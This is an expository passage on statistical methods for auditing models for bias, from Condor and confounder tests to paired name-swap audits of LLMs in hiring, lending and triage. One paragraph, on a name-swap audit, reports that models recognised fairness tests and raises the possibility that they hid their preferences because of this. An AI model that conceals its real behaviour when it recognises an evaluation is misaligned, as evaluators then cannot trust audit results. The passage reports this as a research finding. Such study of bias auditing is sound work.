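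An auditor with access to a model's internals can sensibly use association to find candidate features and then test them by changing them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, calls a feature a "candidate" if it passes the association step, "validated" if it also survives further checks and comparisons with matched controls, and "causal" only if it passes intervention tests as well.

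If deleting an internal feature changes a hiring model's scores, the model uses that feature, but the feature may not represent sex. It might be active on women's names and also on the names of certain schools or jobs. An audit for a protected attribute therefore has to show that the feature tracks the attribute when those other characteristics are held fixed, and that changing the feature alters the decision.

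## Testing outputs against an attribute, given merit or the true outcome

Some audits need only a log of a model's outputs and the attribute of each case. The attribute does not have to be an input to the model, so these tests suit a hiring tool that never receives applicants' ages or an X-ray model with no field for the scanner. The auditor checks whether the outputs still vary with the attribute among cases with the same merit, meaning the same permitted features W, such as income and repayment history, or among cases with the same true outcome Y, such as having repaid a loan.

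Redrawing the attribute is much easier here than redrawing part of an image, because the auditor needs the distribution of A given a few permitted features or one outcome, rather than the distribution of some pixels given all the others. If A and Y are both yes-or-no variables, the distribution of A given Y is just two probabilities. The auditor can avoid estimating them by shuffling A among the people who repaid and, separately, among those who defaulted.

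Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give these hypotheses a common form. *Conditional parity* holds if the output has the same distribution in every group among cases with the same values of the chosen variables. Choosing no variables gives *demographic parity*, which compares whole groups, and choosing the true outcome gives *equalised odds*. If a score satisfies conditional parity, so does any decision that depends only on that score. But decisions can satisfy it even when the scores don't, as when a lender approves everyone. An auditor should therefore test the scores if the log contains them.

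### Condor: comparing people with the same qualifications

Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, introduce a method called Condor for auditing a ranking, such as a list of job applicants in order of preference. The auditor has the ranking, the attribute and the permitted features, but cannot query the system that made the ranking. The null hypothesis is that rank and attribute are independent given the permitted features. The test has five steps:

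1. For every pair of people, measure how similar they are in their permitted features, in their attribute and in their rank. With n people, this gives three n × n tables, K_W, K_A and K_R.
2. Remove whatever the permitted features can predict about the attribute and the rank. Condor does this by multiplying K_A and K_R on both sides by M = I − K_W(K_W + nεI)⁻¹, where ε is a small number, 0.001 by default. This is a flexible form of regression, and MK_AM and MK_RM describe the similarity of the residuals.
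3. Convert these similarities to distances and compute their *distance correlation*. It is high if pairs of people who differ in their residual attribute also tend to differ in their residual rank. The result, between 0 and 1, is the Protected Attribution Score.
4. Estimate the distribution of the attribute given the permitted features, for example by logistic regression. Redraw everyone's attribute from it 1,000 times and recompute the score each time.
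5. Take as the p-value the share of redrawn scores that are at least as large as the real one.

The last step omits the added 1, which matters little with 1,000 redraws and a 5% threshold. A wrong distribution in step 4 matters more. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the test is exact only if the auditor knows this distribution. Using the residuals gives some protection, but not if the permitted features completely determine the ranking.

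The method is also slow for large datasets. One dataset in the study has 48,842 people. At that size, each table has about 2.4 billion entries, and every redraw requires multiplying such tables. Ferrara and colleagues suggest standard approximations to reduce the computation.

Condor combines this test with an ordinary test of whether rank and attribute are associated overall. The two results together give one of four readings:

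| | Rank and attribute independent given permitted features | Rank and attribute dependent given permitted features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent overall | No influence | "Causally impossible" |
| Dependent overall | Indirect influence, through the permitted features | Direct influence |

Model P would get the "indirect influence" reading if the auditor permits the postcode, and Model D would get "direct influence".

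### What Condor found

The first experiments used simulated rankings of 1,000 people. Ferrara and colleagues separately varied the weight of the protected attributes in the ranking score and how strongly those attributes were related to the permitted features. Condor's p-values were high when the weight was zero, and low or close to 0.05 when it was positive. An older method based on distance correlation rejected the null hypothesis in almost every setting, including those where it was true.

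These results are encouraging but incomplete. They are p-values for each setting, not rejection rates over many repetitions, so they do not measure how often Condor wrongly rejects. Ferrara and colleagues also write that no method should reject when the permitted features contain all the information about the attributes. They place one row of their simulations in this category, but report that Condor rejected there whenever the weight was positive. Their formula for the simulated data makes the features and attributes independent in that row, so rejecting is correct there.

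The next experiments used artificial rankings with real features from Adult, a set of American census records, and COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants. Each ranking score mixed a prediction from the permitted features with a prediction from the protected attributes. Condor rejected the null hypothesis more strongly as the weight on the protected-attribute prediction grew. On COMPAS, it reported no influence when that weight was below 0.5. Any positive weight is a direct influence by construction, so these were missed detections, although Ferrara and colleagues call the results correct.

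As a control, they replaced the protected attribute with random noise. Condor correctly gave high p-values, while two of the three competing methods rejected the null hypothesis. This control can identify methods that reject even when the attribute is irrelevant, but it is a weak check on the distribution estimated in step 4.

Condor labelled most protected attributes "no influence" in five real datasets: Adult, COMPAS, law school admissions, Portuguese school pupils, and smartphone users' stress levels. It labelled race in the Adult data "direct influence".

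Ferrara and colleagues describe this as a fully black-box setting, but they used each dataset's own target column as the ranking, not the output of a ranking system. In Adult, that column records whether a person has a high income, so they found that race was associated with income among people with the same recorded education, occupation and other features. This tests the label-level null and gives no information about any deployed model.

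### When "direct influence" is something else

The causal reading depends on three assumptions. First, the permitted features cause the ranking, and the ranking system has no other information except possibly the protected attribute. Second, the ranking does not cause the features. Third, nothing causes the protected attribute. This last assumption is reasonable for race but less so for disability, which an accident at work can cause.

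The assumption about other information often fails in hiring. Suppose an employer ranks applicants partly by a professional certificate that fewer women than men hold, and the log doesn't record who has it. Among applicants with the same recorded features, men will tend to rank higher. Condor will report a direct influence of sex, even if the employer never considered sex. The certificate could still be an unfair requirement.

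A badly measured qualification has the same effect. Suppose the lender runs Model P, which uses only the postcode, but the log has the wrong postcode for a random 10% of applicants. Among applicants with a recorded postcode of 1, almost everyone with A = 1 really lives there, because few people in the other postcode have that attribute. Of those with A = 0, only half do:

P(Z = 1 | A = 1, recorded 1) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99

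P(Z = 1 | A = 0, recorded 1) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.50

Their average scores are therefore 0.70 and 0.60. The gap of 0.10 is half the gap under Model D, although Model P never receives A. Even if the auditor redraws A from exactly the right distribution given the recorded postcode, the centred statistic for 200 applicants would be about nine standard deviations above the average redraw, and more data would strengthen this false reading.

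An unrecorded qualification can make the test reject even if it is equally common in both groups. Suppose that diligence raises both a recorded exam mark and an unrecorded interview mark, and that one group has had worse schooling. Among applicants with the same exam mark, those with worse schooling will tend to be more diligent and so interview better. The same effect linked breakfast to diabetes among patients with the same glucose reading.

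The cell marked "causally impossible" can also contain real discrimination. In the model that subtracts ten points from every woman's score, sex and score are independent overall but dependent given income if women's higher incomes exactly offset the penalty. The proof that this combination is impossible assumes that every causal path produces an association, which is false when paths cancel. Ritov and colleagues consider such cancellation rare in practice, but an auditor who finds this combination should investigate it.

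Concluding either "no influence" or "indirect influence" means taking a non-rejection as proof of independence. A small sample or an insensitive statistic can therefore make direct influence look like either one.

### Holding the true outcome fixed

The auditor can instead compare people with the same true outcome. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, uses this approach to find spurious features in medical models. The *partial confounder test* has the null hypothesis

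f(X) ⊥ A | Y

where A is a possible confounder, such as age or the scanning site. If older people are more likely to have a disease, even a perfect diagnostic model's predictions will be associated with age. The test asks whether they are more closely associated with age than the diagnosis explains.

The auditor first estimates the distribution of A given Y. Spisak fits a smooth curve with normally distributed noise if the attribute is numerical, and uses a form of logistic regression if it is categorical. The conditional permutation test then reorders the real values of A in ways that are plausible given Y. The test statistic is R², the share of the variation in the predictions that A accounts for. The p-value is the share of permuted copies whose R² is at least as large as that of the original data, again without the added 1. The auditor need not refit the model or assume anything about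 how its predictions are distributed.

The *full confounder test* has a different null hypothesis, f(X) ⊥ Y | A, which states that the predictions f(X) carry no information about the true outcome Y once the confounder A is known. Rejecting this hypothesis is a good result for the developer, because it means that the model does more than detect the confounder.

In Spisak's simulations, the partial test kept its false positive rate near 5% except when the data were extremely far from normal. With 1,000 cases, it had 94% to 100% power to detect a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance of the predictions. With 100 cases, a confounder had to explain about 12% for the power to reach 75% to 98%. The simulated confounder had a simple additive effect on the predictions. Like the centred statistic, R² can miss an effect that changes direction between groups of patients.

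### Age, scanning sites and head movement

Spisak then tested models that use brain scans to make predictions from how activity in different brain regions varies together. One model predicted the intelligence-test scores of 999 people in the Human Connectome Project. Another predicted autism diagnoses for 866 people in ABIDE, a collection of scans from many centres. Each model's predictions were for people outside its training data.

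| Prediction | Possible confounder | p-value, uncorrected model | p-value after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-test score | Acquisition batch | < 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence-test score | Age group | < 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Autism diagnosis | Scanning site | < 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Autism diagnosis | Head movement | < 0.0001 | 0.59 |

ComBat, a standard method for removing differences between batches of data, reduced the site bias in the autism model but did not eliminate it. Site accounted for 16.9% of the variation in the model's predictions before correction and 5% after, compared with only 1.9% of the variation in diagnoses. An auditor who knew only that the developers had applied a correction would have missed the remaining bias.

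Another correction, which subtracts each site's predicted effect from every brain measurement, gave a p-value of 1.0. This means that practically every permuted copy was at least as strongly associated with the predictions as the real sites were. The correction had left less association than chance alone would produce. The p-value looks perfect because the test counts only unusually strong associations and cannot flag an overcorrection.

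Removing the site bias raised the autism model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, while removing the effect of head movement lowered it slightly, to 0.69 or 0.70. The model may have relied on movement as a shortcut, or the correction may have removed real signs of autism that correlate with movement, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

### When the label is wrong

In *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied both confounder tests to data from 28,088 people in UK Biobank, a health study. They trained models to predict seven sleep traits, such as insomnia and snoring, from 4,677 brain measurements. The models performed poorly, with balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.59; guessing would give 0.50.

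The partial test found that age and sex influenced the best models for every trait except chronotype (whether someone is a morning or evening person). Chronotype also had the fewest usable cases, so its test may have had less power. The full test found that age and sex did not fully explain any of the models' predictions. Even so, models given only age and sex predicted most traits about as well as the brain models did. The full test can reject when the brain measurements add very little, so a rejection is weak evidence that they are useful.

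The sleep labels came from people's answers to single questions, which Raimondo and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. A noisy label can cause the partial test to reject even if the model does not use the attribute improperly.

Suppose that half of older patients and a tenth of younger ones have a disease, and that a model detects it perfectly without using age. The recorded diagnosis is wrong for a random 10% of patients in both groups. Among patients whose records say they are ill, the model predicts illness for

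- 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% of the older patients
- 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50% of the younger patients

The disease is rarer in the younger group, so a larger share of that group's recorded cases are false diagnoses. The model differs from the labels only in being more accurate. Its predictions therefore depend on age given the recorded diagnosis, and the test will reject with enough data.

A label can also be too coarse. An autism diagnosis is yes or no, but one centre may recruit people with more pronounced autism than another. A model that responds to the degree of autism would then score people with the same diagnosis differently at the two centres. Spisak's result for scanning sites is still good evidence of a problem, because scanners are known to leave distinctive traces in their images, but the p-value alone does not show that the scanner was the cause.

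### Testing equalised odds by resampling

The partial confounder test and a test of equalised odds have the same null hypothesis. In *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, Romano, Bates and Candès (2020) developed what they describe as the first formal test of whether a prediction rule violates equalised odds. The test redraws each person's attribute from its distribution given the true outcome, creating "fair dummies".

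The auditor trains a separate model to predict the audited model's output from A and Y, then measures the separate model's error on new cases with the real attributes and with the dummies. If the error is lower with the real attributes than with nearly all the dummies, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. This is a version of the holdout randomisation test with the audited model's output as the outcome. It works for numerical predictions without assuming a linear relationship.

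Romano and colleagues also used the dummies in training, penalising a model if its outputs made these redrawn attributes distinguishable from the real ones. In one simulation, two features, X_1 and X_2, had the same distribution in both groups, but the outcome was 2X_1 + X_2 plus noise in the majority group (90% of the population) and X_1 + 2X_2 plus noise in the minority. The table gives the typical size of each model's errors, where 1 is the best achievable.

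| Model | Error, majority | Error, minority | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without A | 1.02 | 1.66 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary, with A | 1.01 | 1.18 | 0.001 |
| Penalised, without A | 1.30 | 1.24 | 0.629 |
| Penalised, with A | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.402 |

The ordinary model without A failed the test, although it had no proxy for A either. It had learned the majority's formula, which fits the minority badly. The penalised model with A passed, although it must have used A to reach an error of 1.06 in both groups, because nothing else in the data indicates which formula applies. A test of equalised odds therefore does not show whether a model uses the attribute.

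In their experiments on real data, Romano and colleagues chose the training settings partly by whether the resulting model passed the test. They acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic, although they used different data splits for the final comparison. An auditor should likewise be cautious about a reported pass if the developer adjusted the model until it passed.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss unfairness towards a group defined by several, such as older women. But the distribution of several attributes given the outcome is harder to estimate, particularly if some are numerical and others categorical. *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) instead estimates the distribution of the outcome given the attributes, and uses it to decide which people's attributes to swap. By Bayes' rule, both distributions give the same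 odds for each swap if the estimates are exact, so the auditor can estimate whichever is easier.

### Summaries of parliamentary speeches

Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) also applied this idea to language models in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*. They tested whether summaries of speeches from the German parliament give information about the speaker's gender or political faction beyond what the speech contains. The test holds the speech fixed because an unbiased summary can reveal the speaker's faction if the speech does.

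This null hypothesis can be false even though the model writes each summary from the speech alone. Simnacher and colleagues show that the null must be true if the model's training data are independent of the test speeches and their speakers. But the models were probably trained on parliamentary records, so a model might recognise a speech and describe it in a way that it learned from other texts about the speaker. The researchers count this as added information because it comes from the training data.

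No auditor can estimate the distribution of a speaker's faction given every possible text. The researchers therefore represented each text as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and used a regression-based test related to the generalised covariance measure. They tested summaries from two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, using about 51,000 speeches for gender and 54,000 for faction. They tried four combinations of embeddings for each model and attribute. All sixteen tests rejected the null hypothesis, and the largest p-value was 0.00022.

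The embeddings are the main reason for doubt. If an embedding loses information about the speaker that the summary preserves, the summary will appear to add it. Most of the apparent bias in the first set of tests, which conditioned on four general-purpose embeddings, came from this loss. When the researchers added an embedding trained to predict the speaker's gender or faction, the test statistic for Gemma's summaries fell from 24.7 to 4.2 for gender and from 34.7 to 11.9 for faction.

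The researchers also simulated attributes that depended only on the speech, so that the null hypothesis was true. When the test used an embedding that contained the relevant information, it rejected the null at most about 12% of the time for categorical attributes. In one setting without that embedding, the false positive rate was 6% with 1,000 speeches, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. The real tests used five times as many speeches as the largest simulation, so even a small loss of information could explain the remaining rejections.

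Simnacher and colleagues list three other explanations that they cannot exclude. The regressions may be inaccurate, the embedding models may have seen the speeches in training, and speeches by the same person are not independent. They argue that the consistency of the results makes these explanations less likely to account for all the results. However, the sixteen tests use the same speeches and overlapping embeddings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among sixteen separate studies would be.

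### Choosing what to hold fixed

The choice of variables to hold fixed can reverse the result of an audit. In the lender example, the gap in average scores between people with A = 1 and A = 0 depends on which people the auditor compares:

| People compared | Gap under Model D | Gap under Model P |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Same postcode | 0.20 | 0 |
| Same recorded postcode, with 10% errors | 0.20 | 0.10 |
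| Same repayment outcome | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The last row uses the earlier repayment chances, which match Model P's scores exactly. Model P still violates equalised odds because, among people who repay, those with A = 1 are more likely to live in postcode 1 and so tend to have higher scores.

The case for holding qualifications fixed is that groups can differ for reasons unrelated to discrimination by the decision-maker. Ritov and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and comparing applicants to the same department revealed a small bias in favour of women.

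One objection to holding permitted features fixed is that any disparity that comes through them then counts as acceptable. American car insurers have long charged more in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to minorities, and they justify this by the risk of accidents there. Critics suspect that the postcode is a substitute for race. Ritov and colleagues point out that a test that holds the postcode fixed can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that insurers may discriminate by postcode. A similar objection applies to Berkeley's admissions if something had discouraged women from applying to the less competitive departments.

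Ferrara (2026), one of Condor's developers, gives arguments for both positions in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. In defence of Condor, Ferrara warns that comparing whole groups can penalise a model for using a legitimate feature, such as education, that is related to gender. Elsewhere, Ferrara argues that equal treatment requires a model's reasoning not to depend on group membership, even indirectly, and proposes checking whether a classifier can predict people's protected attribute from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. Model P would pass Condor if the postcode were permitted, but it would fail this check because the postcode's Shapley value reveals a lot about A.

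Holding the true outcome fixed means nobody has to agree on a list of permitted features. It also allows perfect predictions, which demographic parity rules out when the groups have different outcome rates. But the recorded outcome must be fair and accurate. If a model predicts arrests and the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, perfect predictions will satisfy equalised odds and reproduce the bias. Lenders also have no repayment record for people they rejected, so the test covers only the applicants they approved.

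A longer list of permitted features also makes the distribution of A harder to estimate and can reduce power. A company that chooses its own list could keep adding proxies until the test no longer rejects. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that this gives decision-makers a way to "game the system" and recommends that domain or legal experts choose the features. The experts should choose them before anyone sees the results. An auditor can also run the test with and without each disputed feature. For Model P, this would show that the whole disparity comes through the postcode, and a court or regulator could then decide whether the lender may use it.

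## Audits that randomise the feature themselves

Most of the tests so far took each person's attribute as given, so the auditor had to know how it varied with the other inputs. An auditor who can query the model can assign the attribute instead. If a coin toss decides whether an application carries a man's or a woman's name, each kind of name has a probability of one half whatever the applicant's income or postcode, so the model-X assumption holds by construction.

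Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, applied the CRT to survey experiments in which people choose between invented profiles with random attributes. The p-values are exact because the researchers set the distribution of the attributes. In one such survey, 1,396 Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit, and the original analysis found little evidence of an average penalty for Mexicans. Ham and colleagues tested the stricter null hypothesis that swapping Mexico for a European country changes nobody's choice, whatever else is in the profile. They rejected it using a form of lasso that includes interactions between attributes.

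### The paired randomisation test

An auditor can also submit the same application to a model twice, in separate sessions, which is rarely possible with human judges. To test the effect of a name:

1. Flip: for each application, toss a coin to decide which of two names the first submission carries. The second submission carries the other name.
2. Query: record the model's output for both.
3. Take differences: subtract the output with name 0 from the output with name 1 to get d_i, and add up the differences to get T.
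4. Re-flip the signs: give each d_i a random sign and add them up again. Do this K times.

The p-value comes from the same formula as in the CRT, with the re-flipped sums in place of the redrawn statistics.

The null hypothesis is that the name does not affect the distribution of outputs for any application. If this is true, the same two outputs were equally likely with the names swapped, which would have changed d_i to −d_i. The real signs are therefore one more set of fair coin tosses, and the real sum is exchangeable with the re-flipped sums. The argument relies only on the coin, so the auditor needs no model of the population. The applications can even be invented, although the finding then applies only to them.

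Suppose the lender approves applicants at random, using Model D's scores as probabilities, and the auditor submits each of 200 applications twice, once with A = 1 and once with A = 0. About 70 are approved only with A = 1 (0.7 × 0.5 = 35%) and about 30 only with A = 0 (0.3 × 0.5 = 15%), so T is about 40. The re-flipped sums average zero with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so T is about four standard deviations above their average. This calculation doesn't use the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that caused problems earlier.

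If the model is deterministic, a single changed output proves functional dependence. The paired test can still show whether the changes tend to favour one name. But T, like the centred statistic, can miss effects that cancel out between postcodes. An auditor who suspects this can use a statistic that allows for interactions, as Ham and colleagues did.

### When the model's answers vary

Many audits of language models report a *flip rate*, the share of decisions that change when the name changes. This rate can be badly misleading for a model with random outputs, because many decisions change even when the auditor submits the same application twice. In the example above, the evidence against Model D comes from the direction of the changes, which split 70 to 30.

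This noise is large in practice. In *Instability Floors* (2026), one clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% of the pairs about caution with controlled substances. For yes-or-no decisions, re-flipping the signs amounts to *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs whose decisions differ and checks whether they favour each version equally often. *Instability Floors* shows that this test is valid even with one run per version, if the cases are independent, because under the null hypothesis noise is equally likely to favour either version. More runs per version reduce the noise and so increase power.

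To audit a single prompt, the auditor needs repeated runs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for any change to a prompt. The auditor collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, and converts each answer to an embedding. The statistic compares the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and altered answers. The auditor then shuffles all 2k answers between the two prompts many times, recomputing the statistic each time. If the change has no effect, the answers are exchangeable and the p-value is valid. A non-rejection means only that the test detected no shift in meaning, as measured by the embedding.

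Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" did. "Child" did not, although one would expect it to, so the test may have had little power. For Gemma-2-9B, three medical roles changed the answers significantly and the other four roles did not. The researchers take such results as a sign that smaller models are less robust.

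A significant shift in meaning does not necessarily mean worse treatment, and scoring the answers with another model can introduce its own bias. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a reward model, which scores answers for use in training, gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. They therefore swap the demographic words by fixed rules, then compare the answers under the same prompt.

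Repeated runs of one application also shouldn't be counted as separate applicants. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the results for each named entity before testing, because with about two billion data points, tiny quirks of a few entities would otherwise look overwhelmingly significant. Similarly, if an audit uses one name per group, the paired test can show that the model treats those two names differently, but not whether the difference is due to race or to something else about the names.

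### What the coin toss does not cover

The test measures the effect of the signal the auditor changed. A name may also suggest age, class, education or citizenship, so randomising it randomises all of these together.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how much the choice of signal matters. They used 14.8 million prompts asking three models for medical, salary or legal advice, and signalled the user's race by a name, an explicit label, dialect or earlier conversation. For each signal, they measured how the answers changed compared with a prompt that had no signal. The changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but the changes for users of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 across different types. In legal advice from GPT-5.2,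 the direction of the racial gap depended on the signal. Switching to a different list of names made almost no difference, so an audit that uses many names can be highly repeatable and still be a poor guide to how a model responds to dialect.

A decision may also change for reasons that have little to do with the group. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models that retrieve résumés for a job can be as sensitive to non-demographic edits as to demographic ones. Auditors can include harmless edits as controls. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each name swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length, and calls the effect systematic if the swap "wins" in more than 55% of cases. But a swap can win only if it changes the verdict, so this criterion misses any model whose verdicts change in less than 55% of cases.

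A test that changes only A leaves its proxies in place. Model P passes any such test, because the postcode on the application stays the same. Likewise, a name-swap audit of a hiring tool does not test whether the tool penalises applicants for attending a women's college or taking a career break.

Finally, a coin toss may produce an application that no real person would send, which is a concern for those who object to interventional replacement in general. The auditor can exclude some combinations without losing exactness, as long as the redraws follow the same restriction, which the auditor knows because it is part of the design. The immigration survey, for example, never showed a doctor without a college education.

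### "The Audit Decides the Verdict"

A study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) then ran a large name-swap audit to test whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage.

The researchers took 12 files in each domain and combined each with 40 full names, five for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40,726 requests. Each model rated single files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked files in sets of four. In each domain and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. They analysed these 36 planned comparisons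 by regression rather than with a sign-flipping test.

None of the 36 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the reversal did not appear. The closest results were slight advantages for Black names in ratings, 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. The lending result would have a p-value of about 0.003 before correction, but the smallest of 36 p-values must be below about 0.0014 to pass by itself. A small real advantage is therefore quite possible, as the researchers acknowledge.

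To check that the audit could detect bias, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit reliably detected the two larger disparities but not the smaller ones, and the effects in dispute are small. After seeing the first results, the researchers added more hiring rankings, which let them rule out a hiring penalty for Black names as large as the 0.067 positions that the aid study reported for Asian names. They could not rule out a penalty that large for Black names in lending or triage.

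Some of the ranking sets contained one file under four names, as in a traditional side-by-side audit. The models gave all four copies the same rank every time. When the researchers showed a model its own request and asked it to pick the purpose from a list, it always picked a test of fairness. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models gave that answer 89% of the time. They may have hidden their preferences because they recognised the test, or they may have tied the copies because the qualifications were identical and the instructions allowed equal ranks. They also tied every set in which the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called 89% of those fairness tests too. Under either explanation, the tied sets gave no information about bias, so the researchers relied on sets that mixed files of different quality. The models described only 2% of those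 as fairness tests in their own words.

Being listed first raised the ranking by 0.11 positions. Measured in standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. An auditor who always lists the same group first would mistake this order effect for bias.

One of the study's own checks shows how easily randomisation can fail. When the researchers tested reworded instructions, their schedule accidentally gave Black names weaker files, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for White names. The name was therefore correlated with the rest of the file, which randomisation is supposed to prevent. Under one version of the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations below White names. When the researchers compared the same files,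 the effect of the rewording was close to zero.

### Audits that do find an effect

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found significant racial gaps in ten of 14 models. They wrote pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked each model whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of its 24,024 pairs, 953 got a callback only with the White name and 443 only with the Black one. If each of those results had been a fair coin toss, the difference would be nearly 14 standard deviations from zero. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured White names.

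Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues report a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names. In the hiring part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, each model made yes-or-no decisions on only 120 applications with Black names and 120 with White names. A one-point gap would be about one decision, so their null result does not contradict the finding for this model. Their average over all five models is more precise and rules out a one-point gap shared by all of them, but only for the 12 files they used. In the larger study, the name changed each newer model's answer in 2% to 15% of pairs. These changes presumably happen when a candidate is borderline, and 12 files may include few such candidates.

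Those percentages also include the four newer models with no significant gap. Each gave different answers within at least 547 pairs, so an average gap near zero doesn't show that names have no effect on a model's answers. Some of these changes may be noise, since even at the least random setting a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

An audit's result also depends on which outcome it measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Every model gave men's versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whereas Gao and colleagues found no model released since 2024 that significantly favoured men for callbacks. A salary estimate can show a small preference that would rarely change a yes-or-no answer.

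But besides the name, the men's and women's versions differed in titles, pronouns and descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Keita and colleagues separated these effects on 300 résumés by combining each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions. Much of the apparent effect of sex came from the wording of the descriptions. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role that they tested. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

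The audits also differ in the context in their prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts were minimal, while *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details such as company names and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details added, it reports differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

Outside hiring, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on 56 pain cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the results ruled out racial or sex differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than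 race or sex, as one configuration gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

### Rewriting a text to change one attribute

An auditor who swaps a name knows exactly which characters have changed. Many features of a text, such as its tone or the apparent age of its writer, can't be changed by swapping a single word, so auditors ask a language model to rewrite the text.

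*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) rewrites texts to check whether classifiers rely on surface cues. A language model first proposes cues, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes a small program to detect each one. The method keeps cues that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. To test whether the classifier relies on these cues, a language model edits the cue out of each text while trying to preserve the meaning. The cue's program checks that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is preserved. A paired t-test then determines whether the classifier's probability for the associated label has fallen.

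The researchers applied this to two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Of ten cues that passed the first step, the rewriting step confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One of the strongest associations, with an odds ratio of 10, was not confirmed for either model. In film reviews, particular words were strongly associated with the labels, but removing them had no significant effect for any of the 13 cues the method could test. This result is reasonable because a negative review should still be negative after an edit that preserves its meaning.

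The accuracy of the check depends on the quality of the edits. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. If the other six all changed the correct label from the associated label to a different one, even a perfect classifier's average probability for the associated label would fall by 6 percentage points, twice the minimum drop that Ravuru and Srivastava require. Ravuru and Srivastava also remove cues that occur together in a single edit, so the measured drop may exceed what any one cue contributes.

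Rewriting also undermines the justification for re-flipping signs, which is that the two versions are interchangeable if the audited model ignores the attribute. This holds for a name swap, where both versions come from the same template, but not for an original text and its rewrite, because the rewriting model may also have corrected the spelling, shortened sentences or changed the tone. The audited model can then respond to those changes while ignoring the attribute.

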